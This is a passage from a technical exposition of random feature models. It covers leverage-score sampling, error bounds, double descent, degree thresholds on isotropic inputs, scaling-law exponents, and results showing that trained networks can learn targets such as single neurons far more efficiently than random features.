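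The distribution that achieves this uses leverage scores. The score of a feature is Σₘ cₘ²/(μₘ + λ), where cₘ is the amount of pattern m in the feature and μₘ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A feature scores highly if it contains patterns that are weak in the kernel as a whole. The λ limits this effect, so a pattern with an eigenvalue far below λ counts at most twice as much as one with an eigenvalue equal to λ. One draws features with probability proportional to the original density times the score, then rescales them so that their average product still equals the kernel.

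Suppose, for example, that the features are waves on a circle and the original distribution draws frequency m with probability proportional to 1/m². Most draws then give frequency 1, and only about one in 165 gives frequency 10. With λ set to the eigenvalue of frequency 10, leverage-score sampling picks frequency 10 about once in 30 draws and frequency 1 only twice as often.

The scores are hard to compute because they depend on the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, call the construction theoretical for this reason. The scores can be estimated from the training inputs, but the direct formula uses the n-by-n kernel matrix that random features are meant to avoid, so a practical method has to approximate this calculation. Features chosen this way also depend on the training inputs, though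 not on the training answers, so they are no longer drawn independently of the data.

### Random ReLUs and functions of limited slope

A function's norm in a kernel space is hard to judge in an application. A limit on its slope is easier to interpret. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, consider functions on the cube [−1, 1]^d that are L-Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. They ask how many random ReLU features are necessary for a root-mean-square error of ε. Up to a constant factor, the logarithm of that number is the smaller of

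(L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2) and d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2).

If L/ε stays fixed while d grows, the number of features grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to L²/ε². If d stays fixed while L/ε grows, the number grows as a power of L/ε, with an exponent proportional to d. If L/ε grows in proportion to √d, the number of features is exponential in d.

For the upper bound, Hsu and colleagues first approximate the target function with a sum of low-frequency waves, which is possible because a function of limited slope has little high-frequency content. Each wave varies in only one direction, so they can write it as an average of ReLU features. A finite random sample of these features then approximates the average, as in the basic theorem. The distribution they sample from depends on L, ε and d but not on the target.

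The lower bound comes from counting waves of the form sin(πK·x), where K is a vector of whole numbers. A wave with an amplitude of around ε stays within the slope limit if the length of K is at most roughly L/ε. In ten dimensions, there are 2,270 different waves with K of length at most 2, and in a hundred dimensions there are 32 million. These waves are orthogonal, so sums of N features can come close to only a small fraction of them unless N is comparable to their number. This is true for output weights of any size. The basic theorem also applies to these waves, but with a very large C.

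Even when the number of features needed grows only as a power of d, it can be too large to be practical. With d = 784 and L/ε = 10, the first expression is the smaller one and equals about 229. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it, but even if that constant were only one tenth, some functions would need more than eight billion features.

These numbers are for the average error over the cube. Earlier upper bounds for the largest error at any point, a stricter measure, are always exponential in d. Both kinds of bound are for the hardest function to approximate with the given slope, so a particular target may be much easier. They do not show whether a trained network could represent the hard functions with fewer units.

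### Learning from n examples

With a finite training set, the model must also estimate its output weights from data. Rahimi and Recht's 2008 theorem covers this too. It bounds how much the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest loss in their class of functions. Apart from constants and the dependence on δ, the bound is

C (1/√n + 1/√N).

The first term is the error from estimating the weights from n examples, and the second is the approximation error described above. The theorem applies to losses that change at most in proportion to the change in the prediction, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. Making the two terms equal requires as many features as examples. With a million examples, the feature matrix would then be as large as the kernel matrix, so random features would offer no savings over the kernel method.

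Rudi and Rosasco proved that ridge regression on n training examples can reach an excess error of order 1/√n with only about √n log n random features. Exact kernel ridge regression guarantees the same order, and no method can guarantee a better one under the same assumptions.

A rough calculation makes it plausible that about √n features are enough. For squared loss, replacing the target f by an approximation g adds the average of (g − f)² to the expected loss. The averaging proof bounds this by C²/N, which falls to the order of 1/√n once N reaches about √n. The 2008 bound has 1/√N instead of 1/N because the hinge loss can grow in proportion to the error rather than its square. Proving that ridge regression on noisy data finds weights this good is much harder, and Rudi and Rosasco's proof requires more features by a logarithmic factor.

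They assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the features are continuous and bounded, and that the kernel is their expected product. They also assume that the answers are bounded, although a more general version allows noise that is only rarely large. Finally, some function in the kernel's space must achieve the lowest expected error possible in that space. For the Gaussian kernel, whose space contains functions arbitrarily close to any target, this essentially means that the target must belong to the space. The penalty λ on large weights is 1/√n if one averages the squared errors over the examples. This corresponds to √n in the ridge formula used earlier, with each feature divided by √N.

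For n = 1,000,000, √n log n is about 14,000 random features. The feature matrix then has 1.4 × 10¹⁰ entries, compared with 10¹² for the kernel matrix. At eight bytes per number, that is about 110 gigabytes instead of 8 terabytes. The ridge solution takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations instead of 10¹⁸, roughly 5,000 times fewer. Processing the examples in batches reduces memory further, because only the 14,000-by-14,000 matrix ZᵀZ has to be kept, which takes 1.6 gigabytes. These figures set the unknown constant in the theorem to 1, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

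With 14,000 features, each entry of the approximate kernel matrix is still off by roughly 0.01, but accurate prediction doesn't require a more accurate kernel. Liu and colleagues treat kernel approximation and prediction accuracy as separate questions, and point out that a good approximation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

### Easier problems can need more features

The 1/√n guarantee covers the worst case within the kernel's space. If the eigenvalues fall quickly or the target is especially smooth, exact kernel ridge regression learns faster, and a random feature model may need more features to match it.

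Rudi and Rosasco describe a learning problem by two numbers, γ and r. γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the size of the kernel's function space. It is near 0 when the kernel's eigenvalues fall very fast. r measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and is ½ for a target that merely belongs to the space. Their theorem for ordinary features covers values of r up to 1. With n training examples, the excess error is of order n^(−2r/(2r+γ)). The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million examples, without constants and logarithms.

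| Eigenvalue decay and target | Excess error | Features drawn without the data | Features drawn by leverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay (γ = 1), r = ½ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faster decay (γ = ½), r = ½ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Very fast decay (γ = 0), r = ½ | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | a constant number |
| Very fast decay (γ = 0), r = 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the third row, ordinary random features save nothing over the kernel method if they must match its full accuracy. Leverage scores help most when the kernel's space is small but the target isn't especially smooth within it.

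Rudi and Rosasco had no lower bound on the number of features needed for prediction, so they checked the theory with simulations. They used spline kernels on an interval, between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and features well matched to the inputs. For each sample size, they counted how many features were needed to bring the excess error within 5% of the exact method's. The counts agreed with the theory to within one standard deviation over 100 repetitions. The simulations support the predicted growth for well-matched features, but they don't test the larger numbers in the column for features drawn without the data.

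They also compared the bounds with those for Nyström methods, which use similarities to sampled training points as features. In the worst case, both methods need about the same number of features. With γ = ½, r = 1 and a million training examples, random features need roughly 4,000 features, while Nyström methods need only 250 sampled points. The theory therefore also shows an advantage to sampling from the data, at least on problems that suit the kernel.

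### Vector outputs and other measures of error

In scientific computing, the output to predict is often a whole function, such as the temperature across a metal plate at a later time. *Error Bounds for Learning with Vector-Valued Random Features* (Lanthaler and Nelsen, 2023) extends the theory to this case. Each random feature produces an entire output vector or function, and training fits one number per feature. With 1,000 examples of 10,000 output values each, the full kernel matrix has 10¹⁴ entries, while ridge regression on 1,000 random features solves a system whose matrix has only a million.

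Lanthaler and Nelsen proved that about √n features give a squared error of order 1/√n, with no logarithmic factor, even if the output has infinitely many dimensions. Following the approach of the 2008 paper, they bounded the error of the fitted model directly instead of analysing the random matrices in the ridge formula. Their result allows the noise to be unbounded and to depend on the input.

The constants in their theorem are explicit but large. With a million training examples, it requires about 3,000 features for a bound that holds with 99% probability. Even if the target has norm 1 and there is no noise, the bound on the squared error is more than 600, while always predicting zero would have an error of at most 1. The theorem correctly describes how the error shrinks as the data grow, but its bound is too loose to estimate the size of the error on a dataset like this one. Exact error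 curves, which are available for idealised data, are more informative about that size.

Neufeld and Schmocker extend the analysis to error measures that don't come from an inner product. They show that the approximation error still falls like 1/√N if one averages the fourth power of the error, for instance, or includes errors in the derivatives. Their general theorem gives no rate for the largest error at any point. The constant for Fourier features contains the integral of |f̂(w)|²/p(w), where f̂ is the Fourier transform of the target, so it is large if the target contains frequencies that the modeler rarely draws. They also show that the number of features needed grows only like a power of d and of 1/ε for targets whose Fourier transform and its derivatives stay below a specific limit as d grows.

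For fitting, they analyse least squares without a ridge penalty, on exact answers and with predictions cut off at a fixed size. The root-mean-square error is then at most a constant times

√(N log n / n) + ‖f‖/√N,

where ‖f‖ measures how large the coefficients in the target's feature representation have to be. Adding features now has a cost, because every extra weight has to be estimated from the same data. The best choice is about √(n/log n) features, or 270 for a million examples, and the squared error is of order 0.004. Rudi and Rosasco's bound for ridge regression is of order 0.001 and allows noise, so the penalty seems to be worth having, although unknown constants make the comparison rough.

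### When the target lies outside the kernel's space

All these learning rates assume that the target lies in or close to a space fixed by the feature distribution. To handle other targets, Lanthaler and Nelsen split the target into a part inside the kernel's space and a remainder. Their error bound includes a constant times the average squared size of the remainder, and neither more features nor more data reduces this term. Choosing a part that follows the target more closely makes the remainder smaller but increases the part's norm, and the bound also grows with that norm.

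The best compromise depends on how far outside the space the target lies. Suppose a score q measures this, where q = 1 means that the target belongs to the space and q near 0 means that it has almost none of the required smoothness. With n training examples and √n features, the squared error is of order n^(−q/2). For a million examples, this gives 0.001 for q = 1, 0.03 for q = ½ and 0.25 for q = 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

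A target can easily have a low score when there are many inputs. For the kernels based on derivatives, the score is the number of derivatives the target has divided by the number the kernel requires. With ten inputs, the kernel must require more than five derivatives, so a target with only one has a score below 0.2. The bound then falls no faster than n^(−0.1), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes at least ten billion times as many examples.

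## What happens when the model, the data and the dimension grow together?

Worst-case bounds can miss the shape of the error curve. Rahimi and Recht's bound C(1/√n + 1/√N) shrinks as the number of features N grows. But when one fits a random feature model by least squares with little or no ridge penalty, the error on new data often falls, rises sharply as N approaches the number of examples n, and then falls again, sometimes to its lowest level. The bound doesn't predict this peak, though it doesn't contradict it either, since it applies to a fit with capped output weights.

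To explain such curves, theorists give up some generality by assuming a specific distribution for the inputs, and they calculate the error itself instead of an upper bound on it. In the simplest version, N, n and the input dimension d all go to infinity in fixed proportions, for instance with three examples and six features per input dimension. Random fluctuations then average out, and the error approaches a definite number.

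### A nonlinear feature as a linear one plus noise

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, carried out this calculation for ridge regression. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, so no direction is special (such inputs are called isotropic), and each weight vector w is a random direction of length 1. The number u = w·x that enters the activation function s is then close to a standard Gaussian. This makes it possible to split the feature into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

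s(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + v z(u).

The coefficients are μ₀ = E[s(G)], μ₁ = E[G s(G)] and v² = E[s(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁², where G is a standard Gaussian. The remainder z(u) has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with u.

For the ReLU, μ₀ is the average of max(0, G), which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The product G max(0, G) equals G² when G is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is μ₁ = 1/2. The mean square of the ReLU is also 1/2, so v² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091 and v ≈ 0.30. The part of a ReLU feature that is linear in the input therefore accounts for about 73% of the feature's variance.

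Under the Gaussian equivalence principle, one can replace z(u) with independent Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every feature and every input, without changing the limiting error, even though u determines z(u) completely. This works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For d = 784, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.036. The linear parts of two features have a correlation of this size, but the correlation between their remainders is at most about its square, 0.0013. When N and n are only proportional to d, the fit cannot use relationships this weak.

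In this regime, the nonlinear part of the features can be replaced by noise, so the model learns only the linear part of the target. The rest of the target acts like noise in the training labels. Mei and Montanari checked this in simulations with d = 100 and n = 300. Their three targets had the same linear part, and the remaining variance of 0.5 came from actual noise, the square of an input, or a product of two inputs. The test errors were very close in all three cases. Replacing the nonlinear part with noise also helps with diffusion models built from random features.

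### The peak at N = n

The equivalence gives a short route to the peak. Take a linear target with variance 1, no noise in the answers, no penalty and fewer features than examples. Let A be the error that would remain with the best possible output weights. In the equivalent Gaussian model, this leftover part of the target is independent of the features, so least squares can't tell it from noise. By a standard result for Gaussian features, fitting N weights to n examples with noise of variance A adds A·N/(n − N) to the error. The total is

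A + A·N/(n − N) = A·n/(n − N).

More features make A smaller but the factor n/(n − N) larger. A is the positive solution of cA² + (1 − c + cN/d)A = 1, where c = μ₁²/v², about 2.75 for the ReLU. With n = 3d and N = n/2, A is 0.31 and the factor is 2, so the error is 0.62. With N = 0.9n, A is 0.16 but the factor is 10, so the error is 1.6, which is worse than always predicting zero. At N = n the error is infinite. Label noise of variance τ² adds a further τ²N/(n − N).

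The model can first fit the training data exactly at N = n, the interpolation threshold. Only one set of output weights does so, and these weights tend to be very large because the feature matrix Z is close to non-invertible. The worked example with three points and three ReLU features showed a mild case of this. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, and as the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the smallest of them. With more features, the model can fit the data using smaller weights. For n = 3d, the error beyond the threshold is 0.028 + 0.145·n/(N − n), which falls steadily as N grows.

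A ridge penalty removes the peak by limiting amplification in the directions where Z is nearly non-invertible. If Z shrinks some combination of weights by a factor of 0.01, plain least squares multiplies the corresponding part of the answers by 100, including any errors. Ridge regression multiplies it by 0.01/(0.01² + λ) instead, which is about 0.1 for λ = 0.1. The penalty hardly changes combinations that Z stretches a lot.

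The table gives the limiting error for ReLU features, n = 3d and the noise-free linear target. The last column uses the penalty that gives the lowest test error for each N. In practice, one would have to estimate this penalty on held-out data.

| Features per example, N/n | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
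| 1 | infinite | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| no limit | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The curve in the middle column is called "double descent". Mei and Montanari point out that in earlier, simpler linear regression models, noise alone caused the peak. In the random feature model, the peak appears even when the labels contain no noise, because the part of the target that the features miss acts as noise. Adding features always helps when the best penalty is used.

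In the last two rows, the best penalty is zero, apparently because very wide models are already regularized. When N is much larger than n, the kernel matrix of the training inputs is, apart from a constant, μ₁² times their inner products divided by d, plus v² on the diagonal. A ridge penalty adds λ to the same diagonal, so v² acts like a penalty. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization, and they found a critical signal-to-noise ratio above which any further penalty makes the model worse. For ReLU features, their formula puts this ratio at μ₁²/v² ≈ 2.75 for any n/d. So if the linear part of the target has more than 2.75 times the variance of everything else, including the target's nonlinear part, a very wide model does best when it fits the training data essentially exactly.

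### Degree k takes about d^k features and examples

Learning anything beyond the linear part takes far more features and data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari study the case where N and n grow like higher powers of d, again for isotropic inputs. They split the target into a linear part and parts of degree 2, 3 and so on. If the smaller of N and n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), the model learns the parts up to degree k almost perfectly and nothing of the rest. The error is then the variance of the higher-degree parts. N and n play symmetric roles in the theorem, so extra features don't make up for a shortage of examples, or extra examples for a shortage of features. The theorem also requires N and n to be well apart, which avoids the peak.

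The threshold arises because there are roughly d^k/k! independent patterns of degree k. N fixed features can't cover them all unless N is about that large, as in Bach's lower bound, and n examples can't determine more than n coefficients. The model learns low degrees first because the degree-k part of the activation function has a fixed amount of variance, which is shared among all patterns of that degree, so each gets a share of order 1/d^k. Patterns above the threshold are each so weak that their combined effect is like noise in the features, which is in effect another self-induced penalty.

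A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d = 3,072. Learning the linear part of a target then takes on the order of 3,072 features and as many examples, the degree-2 part 9.4 million of each, and the degree-3 part 29 billion. Dividing by k!, where k is the degree, would lower the last two figures to 4.7 million and 4.8 billion. With 9.4 million features, the matrix ZᵀZ would take up about 700 terabytes. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection at this size, has 60,000 images, about 20 times d. If they were isotropic, a random feature model could learn only the linear part of the labelling rule, no matter how many features it had. A trained network can learn some targets below these thresholds by finding the few directions that those targets depend on.

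The theorem needs an activation function with components of every degree, which the plain ReLU lacks. It equals half of u plus half of |u|, so beyond the linear part it has only even degrees. On isotropic inputs, ReLU features can't learn a degree-3 part of the target function from any number of examples unless they include random shifts bᵢ.

The preference for low degrees also affects what a model does on inputs unlike any in its training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied targets that depend on only a few of many inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, when some combinations of values never occur in training. They proved that random feature models then learn, in effect, the lowest-degree function that fits the data. In one example, the target is the majority vote of three people, and the first two never both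 vote −1 in the training data. The true rule has degree 3, but a rule of degree 2 fits all the data. If the first two vote −1 and the third votes 1, the simpler rule gives 1, although the majority is −1.

### Structured inputs and built-in invariances

Real images are far from isotropic. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few broad patterns account for most of the variation. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) measured the variance of CIFAR-10 along its j-th strongest direction and found that it falls roughly like j^(−1.3). If that law held for all 3,072 directions, the first 100 would contain about 85% of the variance. For a target that depends mainly on those 100, learning the degree-2 part might take around 10,000 (100²) features and examples instead of 9.4 million (3,072²). This is only a rule of thumb, since the directions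 aren't equally strong, but it shows how much the raw dimension can overstate the number of features and examples needed.

Another saving comes from knowing that the answer doesn't change under certain transformations. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if it moves three pixels to the left. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, built this into the features by averaging each one over all shifts of the input, with pixels that leave on one side coming back on the other:

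(1/d) [s(w·x) + s(w·x shifted by 1) + … + s(w·x shifted by d − 1)],

where the shift applies to the input x. This is a random version of a simple convolutional network, the kind of network long dominant in image recognition. Mei and colleagues proved that for targets with this invariance, the averaged features reduce both the number of features and the number of examples by a factor of about d. Degree k then takes d^(k−1) instead of d^k, because far fewer patterns are unchanged by every shift.

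The theorem covers images with one number per pixel. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 1,024 shifts, so the same counting suggests that averaging over them cuts the number of training examples needed by a factor of about a thousand, to 9,000 for degree 2 and 28 million for degree 3. Most datasets are still too small for learning the cubic part. Each averaged feature also takes more computation.

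Adding every shifted copy of each training image to the data gives the same gain in accuracy without new features, at least for exact kernel methods, where the two procedures are mathematically equivalent. According to Mei and colleagues, fitting an ordinary kernel model and then averaging its predictions over shifts gives no significant gain, because the model has already used its examples to fit patterns that the averaging removes. The gain depends on how many patterns the invariance rules out, not on the number of transformations. In one of their examples there are infinitely many shifts, but the saving is only a factor of d.

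### One formula for any dimension

Theories that assume fixed ratios or powers of d are hard to apply to a real dataset. With d = 3,072 and N = 10,000, N is about 3.3d and also about d^1.15, and the theories for these two cases differ. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, call the choice of scaling fundamentally artificial. They derived a formula for the test error that depends not on d but only on N, n, λ, the noise level, the eigenvalues of the kernel and the amount of each pattern in the target.

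The main step is to solve one equation for an effective penalty ν, which combines λ with the effects of limited features and data. On average, the model learns a fraction ψ/(ψ + ν) of a pattern with eigenvalue ψ, so it learns most of each pattern whose eigenvalue is well above ν and little of those well below. For typical kernels, the formula has a relative error of order 1/√N + 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features and as many examples, the predicted value should be off by a few per cent.

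The proof assumes that the patterns fluctuate in a well-behaved way. Defilippis and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for many nonlinear features, but they expect the formula to hold more widely, and it matched their experiments on real and synthetic data. They also used it to find the smallest number of features that reaches the best possible learning rate. Rudi and Rosasco had only an upper bound on that number.

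### Random features as a model of scaling laws

The error of large neural networks tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. These scaling laws help developers decide how large a model to train. Researchers have no complete theory of what determines the exponents, but they can calculate the exponents for a random feature model.

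The calculation assumes that the kernel's k-th eigenvalue falls like k^(−α) and that the target's variance beyond the first k patterns falls like k^(−αβ). When β is small, the target is hard to learn because much of its variance is in patterns that the features barely express. At β = 1, the target is on the borderline of belonging to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

With unlimited data, N features can capture at best the first N patterns, so the error falls like N^(−αβ), as long as β is below 2. Gradient descent learns a pattern with eigenvalue ψ in a time of about 1/ψ, so after t steps it has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) patterns, which leaves an error of order t^(−β). If every step uses fresh examples, t also measures the amount of data. For isotropic inputs, the error drops in steps at d, d² and d³ instead of following a smooth power law, because the eigenvalues come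 in huge groups, one for each degree, and are equal within each group.

Paquette and colleagues proved that power laws in the inputs survive a random nonlinear layer when the inputs are Gaussian and the activation function is a polynomial. If the variances of the inputs fall like j^(−α) with α above 1, the eigenvalues of the random features fall like (log^(p−1)(j + 1)/j)^α over almost their whole range, where p is the degree of the polynomial. So the exponent stays the same, with a logarithmic correction that grows with p. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, but in their simulations the spectrum of ReLU features decayed at close to the same rate. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with CIFAR-10 images changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few per cent.

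At realistic sizes, the logarithms are still noticeable. For inputs with α = 1.31 and activation functions of degree 2 or 3, the exponent measured from the first 200 eigenvalues is only 1.06 to 1.17, so someone measuring it could easily conclude that the layer had changed the exponent.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, added noise to training as a rough model of stochastic gradient descent. The error first falls as the model learns the target, then rises as noise builds up in the weights. With eigenvalues that fall as k^(−1.5), the lowest error on this curve falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. The best time to stop depends on the noise level and on α, but not on n or N. Simulations with 100 features and 100 examples agreed, although finite-size effects made the lowest error harder to predict.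 The target is built from the same N features as the model, so the result covers the effects of data and noise but not approximation error.

Because the features stay fixed, the model also helps isolate other influences on scaling. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses it to compare optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, without feature learning affecting the results. It puts α at about 1.8 to 2.2 for typical language embeddings, steeper than the 1.3 for CIFAR-10 pixels.

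### Where trained networks depart from these exponents

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the calculation to a simple network whose features change during training. For targets inside the kernel's space (β above 1), feature learning can lower the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponents. For harder targets, the error falls like t^(−2β/(1+β)) instead of t^(−β), so the exponent nearly doubles when β is close to zero. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually have these harder targets.

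The table shows this for α = 1.3 and β = 0.5. Compute is N times t, split optimally between N and t.

| Resource | Random features | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps t | t^(−0.50) | t^(−0.67) |
| Number of features N | N^(−0.65) | N^(−0.65) |
| Compute C | C^(−0.28) | C^(−0.33) |

A thousand times more compute would therefore reduce the error by a factor of about 7 with random features and nearly 10 with feature learning. Feature learning is faster because a target outside the kernel's space keeps the output weights growing, and in this network larger output weights make the features grow too. This strengthens the effective kernel during training, so later patterns are learned faster than they would be with a frozen kernel.

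Experiments on real networks partly confirm this. Bordelon and colleagues trained networks with several nonlinear layers to fit functions on a circle, where they could set β exactly, and the new exponents matched the results well on both easy and hard targets. The exponents also matched on an enlarged set of about a million handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional network followed the predicted law at first but later improved faster than predicted. So on natural images, even the theory with feature learning underestimates the improvement from training, and the random feature exponents underestimate it more.

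Training also changes the spectrum inside a network. Paquette and colleagues measured this in three kinds of network using CIFAR-10 images, whose own exponent they put at 1.35 for this comparison. In fully connected networks with random weights, the decay became flatter from layer to layer. After training, the exponent in the last layer was 1.40 for a ResNet-20 (a convolutional network with shortcut connections), 1.46 for a plainer convolutional network and 1.53 for a fully connected one. Trained networks seem to concentrate their activity on fewer patterns than random ones. But the differences are modest, and no larger than the logarithmic corrections can produce in a single random layer.

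The unchanged exponent for N in the table may not hold for real networks. In Bordelon and colleagues' network, training can strengthen or weaken combinations of the initial N features, but it can't create a feature outside their span. N therefore limits the patterns the network can learn just as it does in a random feature model. Real networks can create features outside that span, and Bordelon and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the faster progress on CIFAR-5M.

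## What can trained networks learn that random features cannot?

Training the hidden layer lets a network create features that no combination of its initial ones can produce. The simplest target that needs such a feature is a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w\*·x + b\*). One trained hidden unit can represent it exactly, whereas a random feature model has to combine units that point in other directions.

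### A single neuron

Random features can fail to fit even a linear target if there are too few of them. Consider a target w\*·x, where x has d dimensions and w\* has length 1, and features wᵢ·x with random wᵢ. Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that with d/2 features or fewer, the squared error is almost certainly at least 1/4, whatever the output weights. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The error stays high because the wᵢ span a random subspace with at most d/2 dimensions, which on average contains at most half the squared length of w\*. A linear target needs only d features, but a ReLU neuron can need a number exponential in d.

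Their main theorem is for standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, with d above some constant. Each feature has the form f(Wx), where the rows of W are random unit vectors and f is any function, so a feature can also be the output of a deep random network. Its root-mean-square size may be at most exp(c₂d). The target's weight vector w\* has length d³. Then there is a bias b\* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 such that, for every w\* of this length, a squared error of 1/50 or less requires

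N · max|aᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d) / (200d⁴).

Here c₂ and c₃ are positive constants, and the statement holds with probability at least 1 − N·exp(−c₃d) over the draw. So either the number of features or the largest output weight must be exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir also prove a version for features of any form, as long as their distribution doesn't depend on the target. This version covers tangent features and similarities to sampled training inputs, but shows only that some w\* is hard, not that all are.

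The proof uses a function that is harder to approximate than a single neuron. Adding about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same direction w but different biases gives a wave that zigzags between −1 and 1 as w·x increases. The vector w has norm d, so in high dimensions the wave goes through many cycles over the typical range of inputs, and waves in two random directions are almost uncorrelated. A fixed feature can't correlate noticeably with many such waves, because its squared correlations with orthogonal functions with mean square 1 add up to at most its own mean square. Its correlation with a wave in a random direction is typically exponentially small in d.

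The wave's own mean square is at least 1/6. If every feature has a correlation of at most exp(−c₃d) with it, expanding the square shows that the error is at least

1/6 − 2N · max|aᵢ| · exp(−c₃d).

A small error therefore requires an exponentially large N · max|aᵢ|. At least one of the neurons in the wave must also be hard to approximate, because accurate approximations of all of them would add up to an accurate approximation of the wave. The features f(Wx) have no preferred direction, so if a neuron is hard to approximate for one direction of w\*, it is hard to approximate for every direction.

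This result is weaker than it sounds because the target neuron's weights have length d³. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can divide both the target and its approximation by d³. The target then has weights of length 1, and the allowed squared error becomes 1/(50d⁶), or 0.00000002 for ten inputs. So for a neuron of this size, the theorem rules out only very precise approximations.

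A rough approximation instead requires N and n to grow as a power of d. On isotropic inputs, a random feature model learns the parts of the target up to degree k once N and n are well above d^k. The table shows what this implies for the target max(0, w\*·x), where w\* has length 1.

| Features and examples well above | For d = 784 | Share of the neuron's variance still missing |
|---|---|---|
| d | 784 | 27% |
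| d² | 615,000 | 3.3% |
| d⁴ | 380 billion | 1.4% |
| d⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8% |

The error keeps falling, but each further drop takes another factor of d², because the ReLU has no components of degree 3, 5 and so on. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that unless the target is a polynomial, no fixed power of d brings the error to zero. This also holds for the neural tangent kernel and for other kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs.

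Gradient descent needs far less data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite a theorem for a network with one neuron and a target neuron with the same activation function. With more than a constant times d log d examples, the training error has a single minimum, gradient descent reaches it from any starting point, and the excess test error is at most of order √(d log n / n). For d = 784, d log d is about 5,200. The activation function must be smooth, bounded and strictly increasing, which excludes the ReLU. Yehudai and Shamir cite similar results for ReLU neurons. These results usually leave out the bias, which the neurons they prove hard for random features have, but they don't expect the bias to be a real obstacle. For smooth neurons without a bias, the positive result for gradient descent and the negative result for random features apply to the same target, so the comparison is exact.

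### Very large output weights don't help

The bound on the product N · max|aᵢ| does not rule out success with a few features and enormous output weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that this is impossible. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) confirmed it in *Approximate is Good Enough*, proving that for ReLU neurons with weights and biases of about the same size as before, the number of features alone must be exponential in d.

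Their proof relies on counting dimensions, as do the lower bounds of Bach and of Hsu and colleagues. N features span at most N dimensions, however large the output weights are. If t targets are orthogonal and each has mean square 1, reaching an average squared error of e therefore requires at least (1 − e)t features. The zigzag waves are only nearly orthogonal, which weakens the bound slightly, but there are exponentially many of them, so the number of features required is still exponential.

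This number grows quickly when the targets are products of inputs. If there are 20 inputs that each equal 1 or −1, they have 2²⁰ (about a million) products, one for each subset of the inputs, and these products are all orthogonal. A model whose features are chosen before the target is known needs more than 940,000 features to reach an average squared error of 0.1.

Exact kernels have the same problem. A kernel prediction combines the similarities to the n training inputs, so it in effect uses n features that don't depend on the labels. Kamath and colleagues prove that a kernel method therefore needs at least as many training examples as the bound requires features.

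These results all concern squared error, but many practical tasks, including image recognition, are classification tasks, where only the predicted class has to be right. Kamath and colleagues show that proving an equally strong bound for classification would solve a long-standing open problem about the size of simple circuits. They prove a weaker bound for targets that copy one of d inputs. For these targets, the number of features and examples that kernel methods need grows in proportion to d, while a direct search needs only about log d examples. Kernels can still handle the problem despite this gap.

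### Why a wide network can fail where one neuron succeeds

These results lead to a paradox, because adding neurons seems to make the network worse. One trained neuron can learn the target from about d log d examples, but a very wide network, under a common scaling, behaves like its neural tangent kernel, which can't learn the target from d^k examples for any fixed k.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari attribute this to the factor that multiplies the sum of hidden units. If the factor is 1/√N and there are 10,000 units, each unit has to change by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1, provided they all change in a helpful direction. The hidden weights therefore barely move, and the network keeps its initial features. If the factor is 1/N, each unit has to change by about 1, so the features change substantially however wide the network is. They argue, partly from numerical solutions, that networks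 with the 1/N factor learn a single neuron from a number of examples proportional to d. Whether a network learns features therefore depends on this factor as well as on whether its hidden weights can change.

### Targets with a few hidden directions

A single neuron is a special case of a multi-index target, which has the form g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x) with k much smaller than d. If k = 1, the target is called single-index. The label depends on the input only through these k projections, but the directions u₁, …, u_k are unknown. A trained network can find the directions and then has only a k-dimensional problem to solve, whereas a random feature model has to cover all d dimensions.

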